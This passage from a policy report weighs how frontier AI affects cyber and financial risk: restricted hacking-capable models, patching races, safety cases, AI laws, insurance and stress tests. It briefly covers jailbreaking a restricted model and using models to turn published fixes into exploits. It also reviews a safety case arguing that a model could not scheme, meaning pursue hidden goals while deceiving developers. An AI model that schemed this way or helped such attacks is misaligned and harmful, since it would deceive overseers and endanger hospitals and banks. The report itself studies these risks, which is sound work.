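The export controls of 12 June also interrupted defenders' access, because Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 along with Fable 5, according to Greenberg Traurig's law firm note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A foreign hospital or software company that relied on the model to find flaws would have had to wait longer or use something else.

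### How financial authorities reacted

According to the law firm Linklaters, the Financial Stability Board's June draft of its sound practices came amid growing concern about cyber security in finance, prompted partly by Mythos. But the FSB (2026) said in its press release that it had not designed the practices for frontier-model risks, so a bank could follow all twelve and still be unprepared for a sudden increase in attacks.

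The most relevant practice in the Financial Stability Board's draft concerns cyber risk. The Board advises firms to install security fixes "promptly but securely" and to consider whether they can keep up as attackers find and use flaws more quickly. If a firm cannot install a fix immediately, it can use virtual patching, which blocks known attacks on a flaw without changing the faulty software. The draft also mentions a British library of disaster scenarios for banks to rehearse. In one scenario from the library's 2026 edition, a criminal uses AI agents to get around a bank's controls, create staff accounts and commit large-scale fraud.

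By August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, was treating frontier AI's effect on cyber risk as the most immediate concern about the technology. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, he asked governments to make safe model release a priority, according to an FSB press release (2026). He also told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as quoted by Martin. Bailey therefore supports limits on models but does not assume that they will hold.

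### How far ahead was the model?

Restricting Mythos Preview makes little sense if attackers could already do the same things with other models. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. An attacker who relies on a new flaw needs both.

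The reviewers combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

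The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Reports of severe flaws from 21 major organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, so defenders were also searching far harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The security company AISLE says some small models that anyone can download recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

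Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Those advantages save defenders a lot of checking. The restriction therefore probably denied less help to attackers who wanted to find flaws than to those who wanted to exploit them.

### How long until anyone can download one?

A restriction stops working once a comparable model is available without safeguards. The most likely source is an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download. Users can remove its refusal training, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

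The best open-weight models remain some months behind the frontier in December 2026. Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months in October 2025, and the AI Security Institute reported four to eight months in December 2025. Both figures are about a year old and are for general ability, not hacking.

A rough estimate is still possible. If leading models other than Mythos Preview followed the trend in exploit writing, they would match it about seven months after its announcement, in November 2026. Open-weight models three to eight months behind them would match it between February and July 2027. Using the ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval widens that range to between October 2026 and January 2028. Faster progress would make these dates earlier.

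Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Six months have now passed. Attackers might not need to wait for those models, because they could steal a restricted model or jailbreak Fable 5. FAR.AI estimated that jailbreaking Fable 5 would cost at least $14,000.

Many serious attacks also don't require a new software flaw. The Change Healthcare attackers, for example, used stolen login details, so a ban on every hacking model would not have kept them out.

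### Can hospitals and utilities patch in time?

Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody writes a fix and the affected organisations install it. The fix can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Google reported in November that hackers were using language models for this, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). So a hospital that is slow to install a fix can be less safe for a time than it was before the fix was released.

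Attackers have become quicker to exploit flaws after a fix comes out. The security company Mandiant found that, among flaws first exploited after their fix was released, the average delay between fix and attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Defenders are far slower. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack.

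Good figures for hospitals and utilities alone are scarce, but rules and past attacks give some idea of how quickly they install security fixes. Under the CIP-007 standard, larger North American grid operators must review new fixes at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install each relevant one or write a plan for managing the risk without it, so an operator could wait 70 days and still comply. Operators have reason to wait because they may have to take equipment out of service to update it. Most water companies have no such deadline.

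Hospitals depend on device makers as well as their own staff to fix security flaws. The FDA's 2016 guidance encourages makers to release a fix within 60 days of learning about a serious flaw, and the hospital then has to install it. In 2022 the FBI cited research in which 53% of internet-connected devices in hospitals had known critical flaws. Some scanners and infusion pumps run software that is too old to update.

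The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows the risks of relying on restriction and of patching slowly. The attackers used a hacking tool apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had kept it secret. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before the attack. Even so, WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, and the health service cancelled thousands of appointments. Two months was enough time for many organisations to protect themselves, but every infected organisation was running versions of Windows that it had not updated or that Microsoft no longer supported.

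### Who gets the head start?

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, describes the original programme as giving access to a few major technology companies. Even after the June expansion, only about 200 organisations were taking part. The US alone has more than 4,000 banks, about 6,000 hospitals and some 50,000 community water systems.

Small firms still benefit indirectly. A rural hospital writes almost no software, so it gains more from Microsoft fixing Windows than it would from having Mythos Preview. Anthropic seems to have chosen partners with this in mind, since many of the new ones maintain code that other organisations use. But nobody in the programme will examine how the hospital has set up its network, and the hospital may have one technician to install all the fixes that follow from the partners' discoveries. A large bank, by contrast,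 has a security team that can use the model on the bank's systems and install fixes within days.

This could shift attacks towards smaller organisations, with consequences for whole sectors. A small supplier may connect to dozens of hospitals or banks, and it is often less well defended than they are. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced defensive tools.

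### The outages of November 2026

Patching faster has its own risk, because a fix can break the system it is meant to protect. Several large organisations had outages within a week of one another in November, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues collected the organisations' explanations.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer |
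| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A fault in its network, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | NSA | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency; security patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

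The NSA outage is the only one that officials blamed on security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after staff installed fixes for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped find the flaws in PHP. Microsoft said AI and agents did not cause its outage, but it has not said what its network fix was for. JPMorgan Chase is a Glasswing partner, but its explanation does not connect its outage to the programme.

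The government said it had no indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. A breach of an unclassified CIA system, which came to light later that month, was a separate cyberattack. The outages are therefore weak evidence that AI is already causing widespread disruption through hurried patching. The NSA case does show that AI can cause disruption this way, even at an organisation with far more technical staff than a hospital. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds the outages more worrying because they were not attacks.

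Installing more fixes makes an outage more likely. If each fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking down an important system, a hospital that installs 100 a year has about a 10% chance of at least one such outage that year, and a hospital that installs 500 has about a 39% chance. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes, so an increase of this size is plausible. The hospital could test each fix on a spare machine first, but that would give attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

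### What a temporary lead is worth

Defenders of the restriction can accept that it will not last. A flaw that Mozilla fixed in May will still be fixed when criminals get a model as good as Mythos Preview, so the criminals will have fewer old flaws to find. Anthropic argues that such models will eventually make software much safer because developers will catch bugs before release, and that the danger lies in the period before the fixes catch up. Even a six-month delay would cover part of that period.

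The benefit depends on how quickly each organisation patches. The table shows the share of vulnerable systems still exposed when attacks begin, assuming that an organisation patches half of its remaining vulnerable systems every *h* days. That share is 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *t* is the number of days from the fix's release to the start of attacks. The 55-day column uses Verizon's figure, and the other two use illustrative values for a fast bank and a slow hospital.

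| Attacks begin after | Fast bank (half in 14 days) | Typical organisation (half in 55 days) | Slow hospital (half in 180 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 78% | 94% | 98% |
| 30 days | 23% | 69% | 89% |
| 90 days | 1% | 32% | 71% |
| 180 days | Under 0.1% | 10% | 50% |

If the restriction delayed attacks from 5 days to 90, the fast bank would remove nearly all of its exposure, and the typical organisation about two-thirds. The slow hospital would remove only about a quarter, though that could still make hundreds of machines safer. Halving the hospital's 180-day patching time would reduce its exposure as much as doubling the time before attacks begin.

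The restriction may not delay attackers for that long. They can study a published fix with whatever models they already have, and in 2023 they often needed only days to turn one into a working attack. But this step requires exploit writing, the skill in which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead. Withholding the model should therefore slow attackers here compared with releasing it freely, even if they still finish before most hospitals install the fix.

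To measure the lead, researchers would need to know when each flaw was found, when the developer released a fix, when organisations installed it and when attackers first used the flaw. Anthropic publishes running totals for its open-source reports and fixes, but they don't cover installation, the step where hospitals and utilities are probably slowest. Regulators could ask a sample of hospitals and utilities for installation dates and publish the results by sector, without naming organisations that are still exposed. Researchers should also run the best open-weight models on the same exploit-writing tests every few months, with the same budget for each model, to see how much of the lead remains.

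They would also need to know how often attackers independently find the flaws that defenders find. In a 2017 study of secret flaws, the research organisation RAND estimated that outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of them within a year. If that were still true, most of the flaws found through Glasswing would have stayed hidden for a long time, and publishing fixes could expose hospitals that are slow to install them to attacks that might not have happened otherwise. If attackers' models now tend to find the same flaws as defenders' models, delaying fixes would be much more dangerous. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same code and counting the flaws they find in common.

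## Who can check a vendor's claims, and with what tools?

Anthropic supplied most of the published figures on Project Glasswing and its own strongest classifiers. A bank or hospital can't repeat the work behind those figures, so it needs someone who can see the vendor's evidence, knows how to judge it and has no stake in the result. Engineers have long used safety cases to organise such assessments. Regulators, auditors and insurers are starting to get access to vendors' evidence, though mostly for purposes other than checking these claims.

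### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this reactor is safe to restart". The writer breaks it into sub-claims that would together make it true and attaches evidence to each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, uses a definition under which a case holds only "for a given application in a given operating environment". Engineers start the case when development starts and update it until they retire the system.

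Reviewers then try to break the argument by looking for "defeaters", which are reasons to think that a claim is false or that the evidence doesn't support it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends recording each defeater with the answer to it. It also recommends writing a countercase, which is a full argument that the top claim is false. The original case isn't finished until its writer can say what is wrong with the countercase.

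Nuclear operators in Britain must have their safety cases reviewed by staff who didn't write them, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can withhold permission for a step such as starting a new reactor if the safety case is inadequate. AI developers don't need a regulator to approve a safety case before they sell a model, and according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), none of the frontier companies had published one by January 2025.

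Google DeepMind has written a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises the main claim as under-specified and the evidence as weak. DeepMind tested what the model did in particular tasks, but claimed that it lacked the ability to scheme altogether. The reviewers judged the document as if a deployment decision depended on it, a stricter standard than research papers normally face.

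### A case for sorting patients' messages

Suppose a vendor tells a clinic that its model's safeguards make it "acceptable" for triage messages (triage means sorting patients by urgency). Nobody can test this claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify the model version, the patient group or the standard for "acceptable".

A testable form of the claim might cover one dated version of the model, configured as the clinic's instructions describe and used to sort written messages from adults during opening hours. The claim would be that the model sends fewer than 1 in 100 emergencies to a slower queue and that a nurse reads every message the same day.

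| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | A challenge | Where public evidence runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises emergencies | The clinic's past messages, which two nurses have sorted separately | Patients describe strokes vaguely | Vendors publish general health scores, not results for this task |
| Safeguards don't block or reroute urgent messages | Logs of refusals and fallbacks | A filter may react to the word "overdose" | Vendors give fallback rates across all users |
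| Hidden text can't change a message's priority | Attacks on the finished product | Attackers adapt | Published tests cover other agents |
| The nurse catches wrong sortings in time | Planted errors | Monday mornings are busy | Trials cover other staff and other tools |
| The evidence survives updates | A fixed version, and repeated tests | The vendor may change its filters without notice | Vendors announce retirements, but not every filter change |
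| The clinic can cope without the model | A morning's practice by hand | Staff may have left or forgotten how | Only the clinic can supply this |

The vendor offered its safeguards as the reason to accept the model, but they can help mainly with hidden text and can do harm by blocking urgent messages. A vendor could show that its safeguards catch hidden text and don't block urgent messages, yet still not show that the model recognises a stroke when a patient writes "my face feels funny".

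Testing the first sub-claim takes more data than one clinic has. If the clinic gets 50,000 messages a year and 1 in 500 is an emergency, it sees about 100 emergencies a year. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a miss rate below 1 in 100 takes 300 emergencies without a miss, or three years of messages. Twelve such clinics could collect them in three months, as long as their patients are similar and the vendor doesn't change the model.

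Small doubts about each part of a safety case add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers how to combine confidence in the parts into confidence in the top claim. If the clinic is 95% sure of each of the six sub-claims and its doubts are independent, it should be only about 74% sure that all six hold (0.95^6). The paper also describes "inability" arguments, which argue that a model can't cause the harm at all. DeepMind used one, but the clinic can't, because any model that can sort messages can also sort them wrongly.

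### Cases written after the decision

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the case "riddled with errors" and found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards open. The Nimrod had flown since 1969, and many of the people involved already assumed it was safe, so they treated the case as paperwork to confirm that.

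A clinic that has signed a contract and announced a launch date would be under similar pressure. To resist it, a clinic could commission the countercase before signing and write down in advance which test results would stop the launch. DeepMind's reviewers, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, likewise set out to show that the system was not safe.

Haddon-Cave thought a properly prepared case would have prevented the loss. *DesCert* (2022), a paper on certifying software, is more sceptical of elaborate arguments. It points out that the Nimrod's case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel must not meet an ignition source outside the combustion chamber. A case that fully covered every possible cause of failure, from poor regulation to bad maintenance, would be too complex to convince anyone. The paper's approach includes a separate monitor that checks whether the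 running system obeys its safety rules. In the clinic, ordinary code could send every message containing "chest pain" straight to a nurse, whatever the model recommends. It would miss a patient who writes "an elephant is sitting on me", but it would work even if the rest of the safety argument were wrong.

There is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) explains that industries mostly use them where accidents are severe but rare, so researchers have too few accidents to measure the effect. Confidence in the method comes largely from the experience of the engineers who use it.

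### State laws on AI developers

Three US states have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage extreme risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

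Only Illinois requires an independent audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have one every year from January 2028, and the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. The developer hires the auditor, as it does for a SOC 2 report, so the auditor's independence depends heavily on the conflict-of-interest rules. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Cooley, another law firm, describes the law as a move from self-reporting to outside verification.

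The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law and follows its own framework. *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* explains that the law concerns catastrophes, such as mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage, and doesn't regulate how businesses use the models. An auditor could therefore give a vendor a clean report on its precautions against biological weapons without looking at how the model sorts patients' messages.

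The penalties are modest. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, written before the governor signed the bill, puts them at $3 million, at most 0.6% of a covered developer's annual revenue. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general enforce the law, and neither specialises in banks or hospitals.

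Employees may be a better source of information than audits. The Illinois law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and to give monthly updates to anyone who reports one. An engineer who believes a manager dropped an embarrassing test could report it, while an auditor might never learn of the test. California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's law has no such provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

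### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

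The safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Before releasing one, the developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a report describing the model's risks, its safeguards and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. This report is close to a safety case. The developer must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or that it could not find anyone qualified.

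The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No US state has nearly as much power over a vendor. But the code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so a bank's validators would learn little from it about lending.

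### Supervising critical suppliers

Financial regulators can also supervise a supplier directly if many firms depend on it. Under DORA, the EU's supervisors published their first list of critical technology suppliers in November 2025, naming 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect a listed supplier and fine it for each day it withholds information. The supplier may reject their recommendations if it explains why, but national authorities can tell banks to stop using the service as a last resort.

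Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designated four cloud providers in July 2026 and five more companies, including Bloomberg and BlackRock, on 17 November (Wraight 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, justified the regime in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* by saying that if thousands of firms rely on one provider, its failure can spread through the whole financial system.

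Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among Britain's nine designated providers or on the EU's first list. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, but the British authorities designated them as cloud providers, and oversight covers only specified services. If a bank runs Claude through Amazon's cloud, the regulators may be able to examine how Amazon recovers from an outage but unable to ask Anthropic how it tests an update. FIS, which is building a Claude-based agent for banks, is on the EU list, so European supervisors might be able to examine the agent through FIS.

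Few essential functions depend on a single AI model yet, and the Treasury wants to keep the number of designations small, which are both reasons to wait. However, the British regime took three years to go from legislation to its first designations, and dependence is growing faster than that. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that, in a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 53% of the AI systems that mattered most to firms came from third parties. The headline figure doesn't show how many of those systems run on the same model, which a regulator would need to know before designating a vendor.

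| Check | Who does it | What they may see | What follows from failure | View of the whole sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | State officials | Published frameworks, incident reports | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation | None |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | Records of the developer's compliance | A critical published report, possible penalties | None |
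| EU code and AI Act | The AI Office | Internal documents and the model itself | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal | Extreme risks only |
| Government test institutes | Public researchers | Whatever the vendor agrees to share | Usually a private warning and a fix | None |
| DORA | European financial supervisors | A listed supplier's records and premises | Recommendations, daily fines, banks told to leave | Yes, for listed suppliers |
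| UK critical third parties regime | The Bank of England, PRA and FCA | A designated supplier's specified services | Directions, public censure, limits on new business | Yes, for designated suppliers |
| Insurance | Private underwriters | Whatever the applicant discloses | A higher price or no cover | The insurer's own customers |

Of the checks in the table, only the two supplier regimes are designed to address many firms failing together, and neither yet covers a company whose main business is AI models. The AI Office can examine a model most closely, but it has no specific duty to count how many banks use it. Letting the AI Office share its findings with bank supervisors could close some of this gap, because the supervisors could compare them with their own records of what each bank depends on.

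### Incident reports

Reports of real failures could show whether the safeguards work in use. The deadlines differ widely.

| Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI developers in California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Large AI developers in New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| Signatories of the EU code | Serious incidents | 2 days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, up to 15 days for other harm |
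| US banks | Serious computer-security incidents | 36 hours |
| EU banks and insurers | Major technology incidents | A first notice within 24 hours |
| US hospitals | Deaths linked to medical devices | 10 working days |

A fault in a model that serves banks and hospitals could produce reports to several authorities under different definitions of an incident, or no reports at all. Suppose an update makes the model slightly worse at reading the accounts of self-employed people, and each of 40 banks refuses 50 more creditworthy applicants a month, or 2,000 in total. The service never goes down and nobody breaks in, so no bank has an obvious technology incident to report.

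Banks may also be unready to report the faults they notice. Crosman's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) describes a Wolters Kluwer study which found that most banks were unprepared to stop or report a malfunctioning AI model. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software, so it benefits from such a finding. British regulators are introducing a single framework under which firms report both incidents and their important suppliers. Combining these records would help regulators spot incidents with a common cause. More than 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Resilience in Financial Services*.

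Aviation offers a model for collecting reports of smaller failures. Since 1976 American pilots have sent confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish them, but it generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. A similar scheme for AI would let a bank report that its agent had misread payslips without the banking supervisor being alerted, and the body running the scheme could tell other banks that use the same model.

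### What insurers' prices could reveal

An insurer loses money if it believes a false safety claim, so its prices indicate how much it trusts the claim. Some insurers have declined to cover AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion. A bank would therefore need to check whether its existing policy covers a mistaken letter from its AI loan agent.

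Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered policies since 2018 that pay out if a system performs below an agreed level, and the start-up Armilla began selling similar cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. The insurer and the customer have to agree on how to measure performance, which most certificates do not require.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, links insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data protection, accountability and effects on society. An agent's developer must pass an audit and have the agent tested at least every quarter for faults such as leaking data or inventing facts. This makes AIUC-1 more informative about a product than ISO/IEC 42001. But the company that promotes the standard also earns money from the insurance. An agent that passes general tests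 may also still not suit a particular bank's borrowers.

In principle, insurance prices could even indicate how likely customers are to fail together. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 100 banks, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. Claims then cost an average of $100,000 per bank each year. If failures are independent, the chance of more than five claims in a year is below 1 in 1,000, so the insurer can hold $50 million in reserve. If its investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, each bank pays another $40,000, for a total of $140,000 before expenses.

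If all 100 banks use one model and fail together, the average cost is the same, but once a century the insurer owes $1 billion. Holding that much in reserve would add $800,000 to each premium, for a total of $900,000. If an insurer charged much more to cover a bank whose competitors share its model than to cover an isolated bank, that would indicate that the insurer expects many failures to be shared.

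Insurers worry about this. In 2025 Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one AI mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. An insurer is likely to cap its total payout for a single event instead of charging $900,000. With a $50 million cap, each of the 100 banks would get at most $500,000 of its $10 million, and the low price would look reassuring.

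Current prices are also weak evidence because insurers have few past claims, and a new company may undercharge to win customers. A premium reflects only the losses that the policy covers, and a refused applicant who never finds out that the agent misread her payslip will not make a claim.

### How a joint stress test would run

Regulators could rehearse the failure of a shared model to find out what would happen. Suppose ten banks use loan agents built on the same model. Before the exercise, each bank lists every service that depends on the model, including services it buys from companies such as FIS. The organisers then write a scenario and tell each bank only what it would see during a real failure.

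On the first morning, the model stops responding. Each of the ten banks receives 500 applications a day and has nine loan officers. An officer can check 60 applications a day with the agent's help but only 12 by hand, so each bank can process 108 itself. It plans to send the other 392 to a second vendor, the same one for all ten banks, which can take another 1,500 applications a day. That is enough for any one bank, so each bank's own test would have passed. But together the banks would need to send 3,920, which is about 2,400 a day more than the vendor could take.

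The organisers give these totals back to the banks and ask what each would do next. Some might restrict lending to existing customers, which would push new borrowers towards the other banks and lengthen the queues there. A second round can therefore show knock-on effects that no bank could have calculated alone. The vendor should take part too, because only its engineers can say how long a repair would take and which customers they would reconnect first.

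In a harder scenario, the model would keep running but produce wrong output. The organisers could alter the output of test copies of the agents to overstate some incomes, then record how long each bank takes to notice, whether it tells anyone, and when the authorities realise that the reports have one cause. They would also need some live tests. Turning off the agent at one branch for a day would be a more reliable way to check the manual procedure than asking a manager in a meeting whether it works.

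At the end, the authorities would compare the results with limits set in advance, such as the longest time borrowers can wait before house purchases fall through. They would count the banks that exceeded a limit at the same time, then run the scenario again with a remedy, such as more officers or a guaranteed share of the second vendor's capacity.

### What authorities have rehearsed

Britain has the most experience of exercises like this. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022) describes a two-day simulation of a major disruption with 50 regulated firms, and *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes a simulated infrastructure failure that forced the whole financial sector to shut down and restart. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that an industry-wide exercise in October 2026 simulated disruption at a global cloud provider.

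The Bank is studying a similar cloud failure in more depth in its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. The test is voluntary, and the Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027. The 2022 test found that firms need another way to make delayed payments, as well as ways to limit the harm from the delay, such as giving customers credit. Similarly, if a shared AI model failed, a bank whose loan agent relied on it could extend existing mortgage offers while it worked through the backlog.

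Business Quarter reports that the Bank will include frontier AI in the 2027 stress test and scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how the authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous AI-related cyber incidents. AI-driven turmoil is also an option for the Bank's next system-wide test of financial markets, but officials had not decided by late October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). That test could examine whether trading agents all sell at once, which an outage exercise would miss.

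The G7 countries rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack across all their financial systems on 18 May 2026, the US Treasury announced. In October Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the group would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, but EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that officials had set no date. The official communiqué, as quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, mentions only a discussion of frontier models' effect on cyber risk and of ways to strengthen collective preparedness. Sellers (2026) writes in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that the planned scenarios resemble the cyber catastrophes insurers have modelled for years. Insurers could therefore help the organisers estimate losses.

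Supervisors are also questioning individual banks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators have asked whether banks use Chinese-developed AI and whether they rely on AI agents for cyber defence. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Sweden's regulator has begun an in-depth review of how banks and insurers protect themselves.

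The published descriptions of all these exercises focus on attacks and outages, and none mentions a shared model that keeps working but gives many firms the same wrong answers. Outside finance, the EU's Cyber Europe 2026 exercise simulated an attack that paralysed railways and seaports at the same time, according to Nhan Dan's *EU tests response to cyberattacks*. A health authority could start with a much smaller exercise. It could ask twenty clinics that use the same triage model to sort their messages by hand for one morning, then count how many emergencies have to wait.
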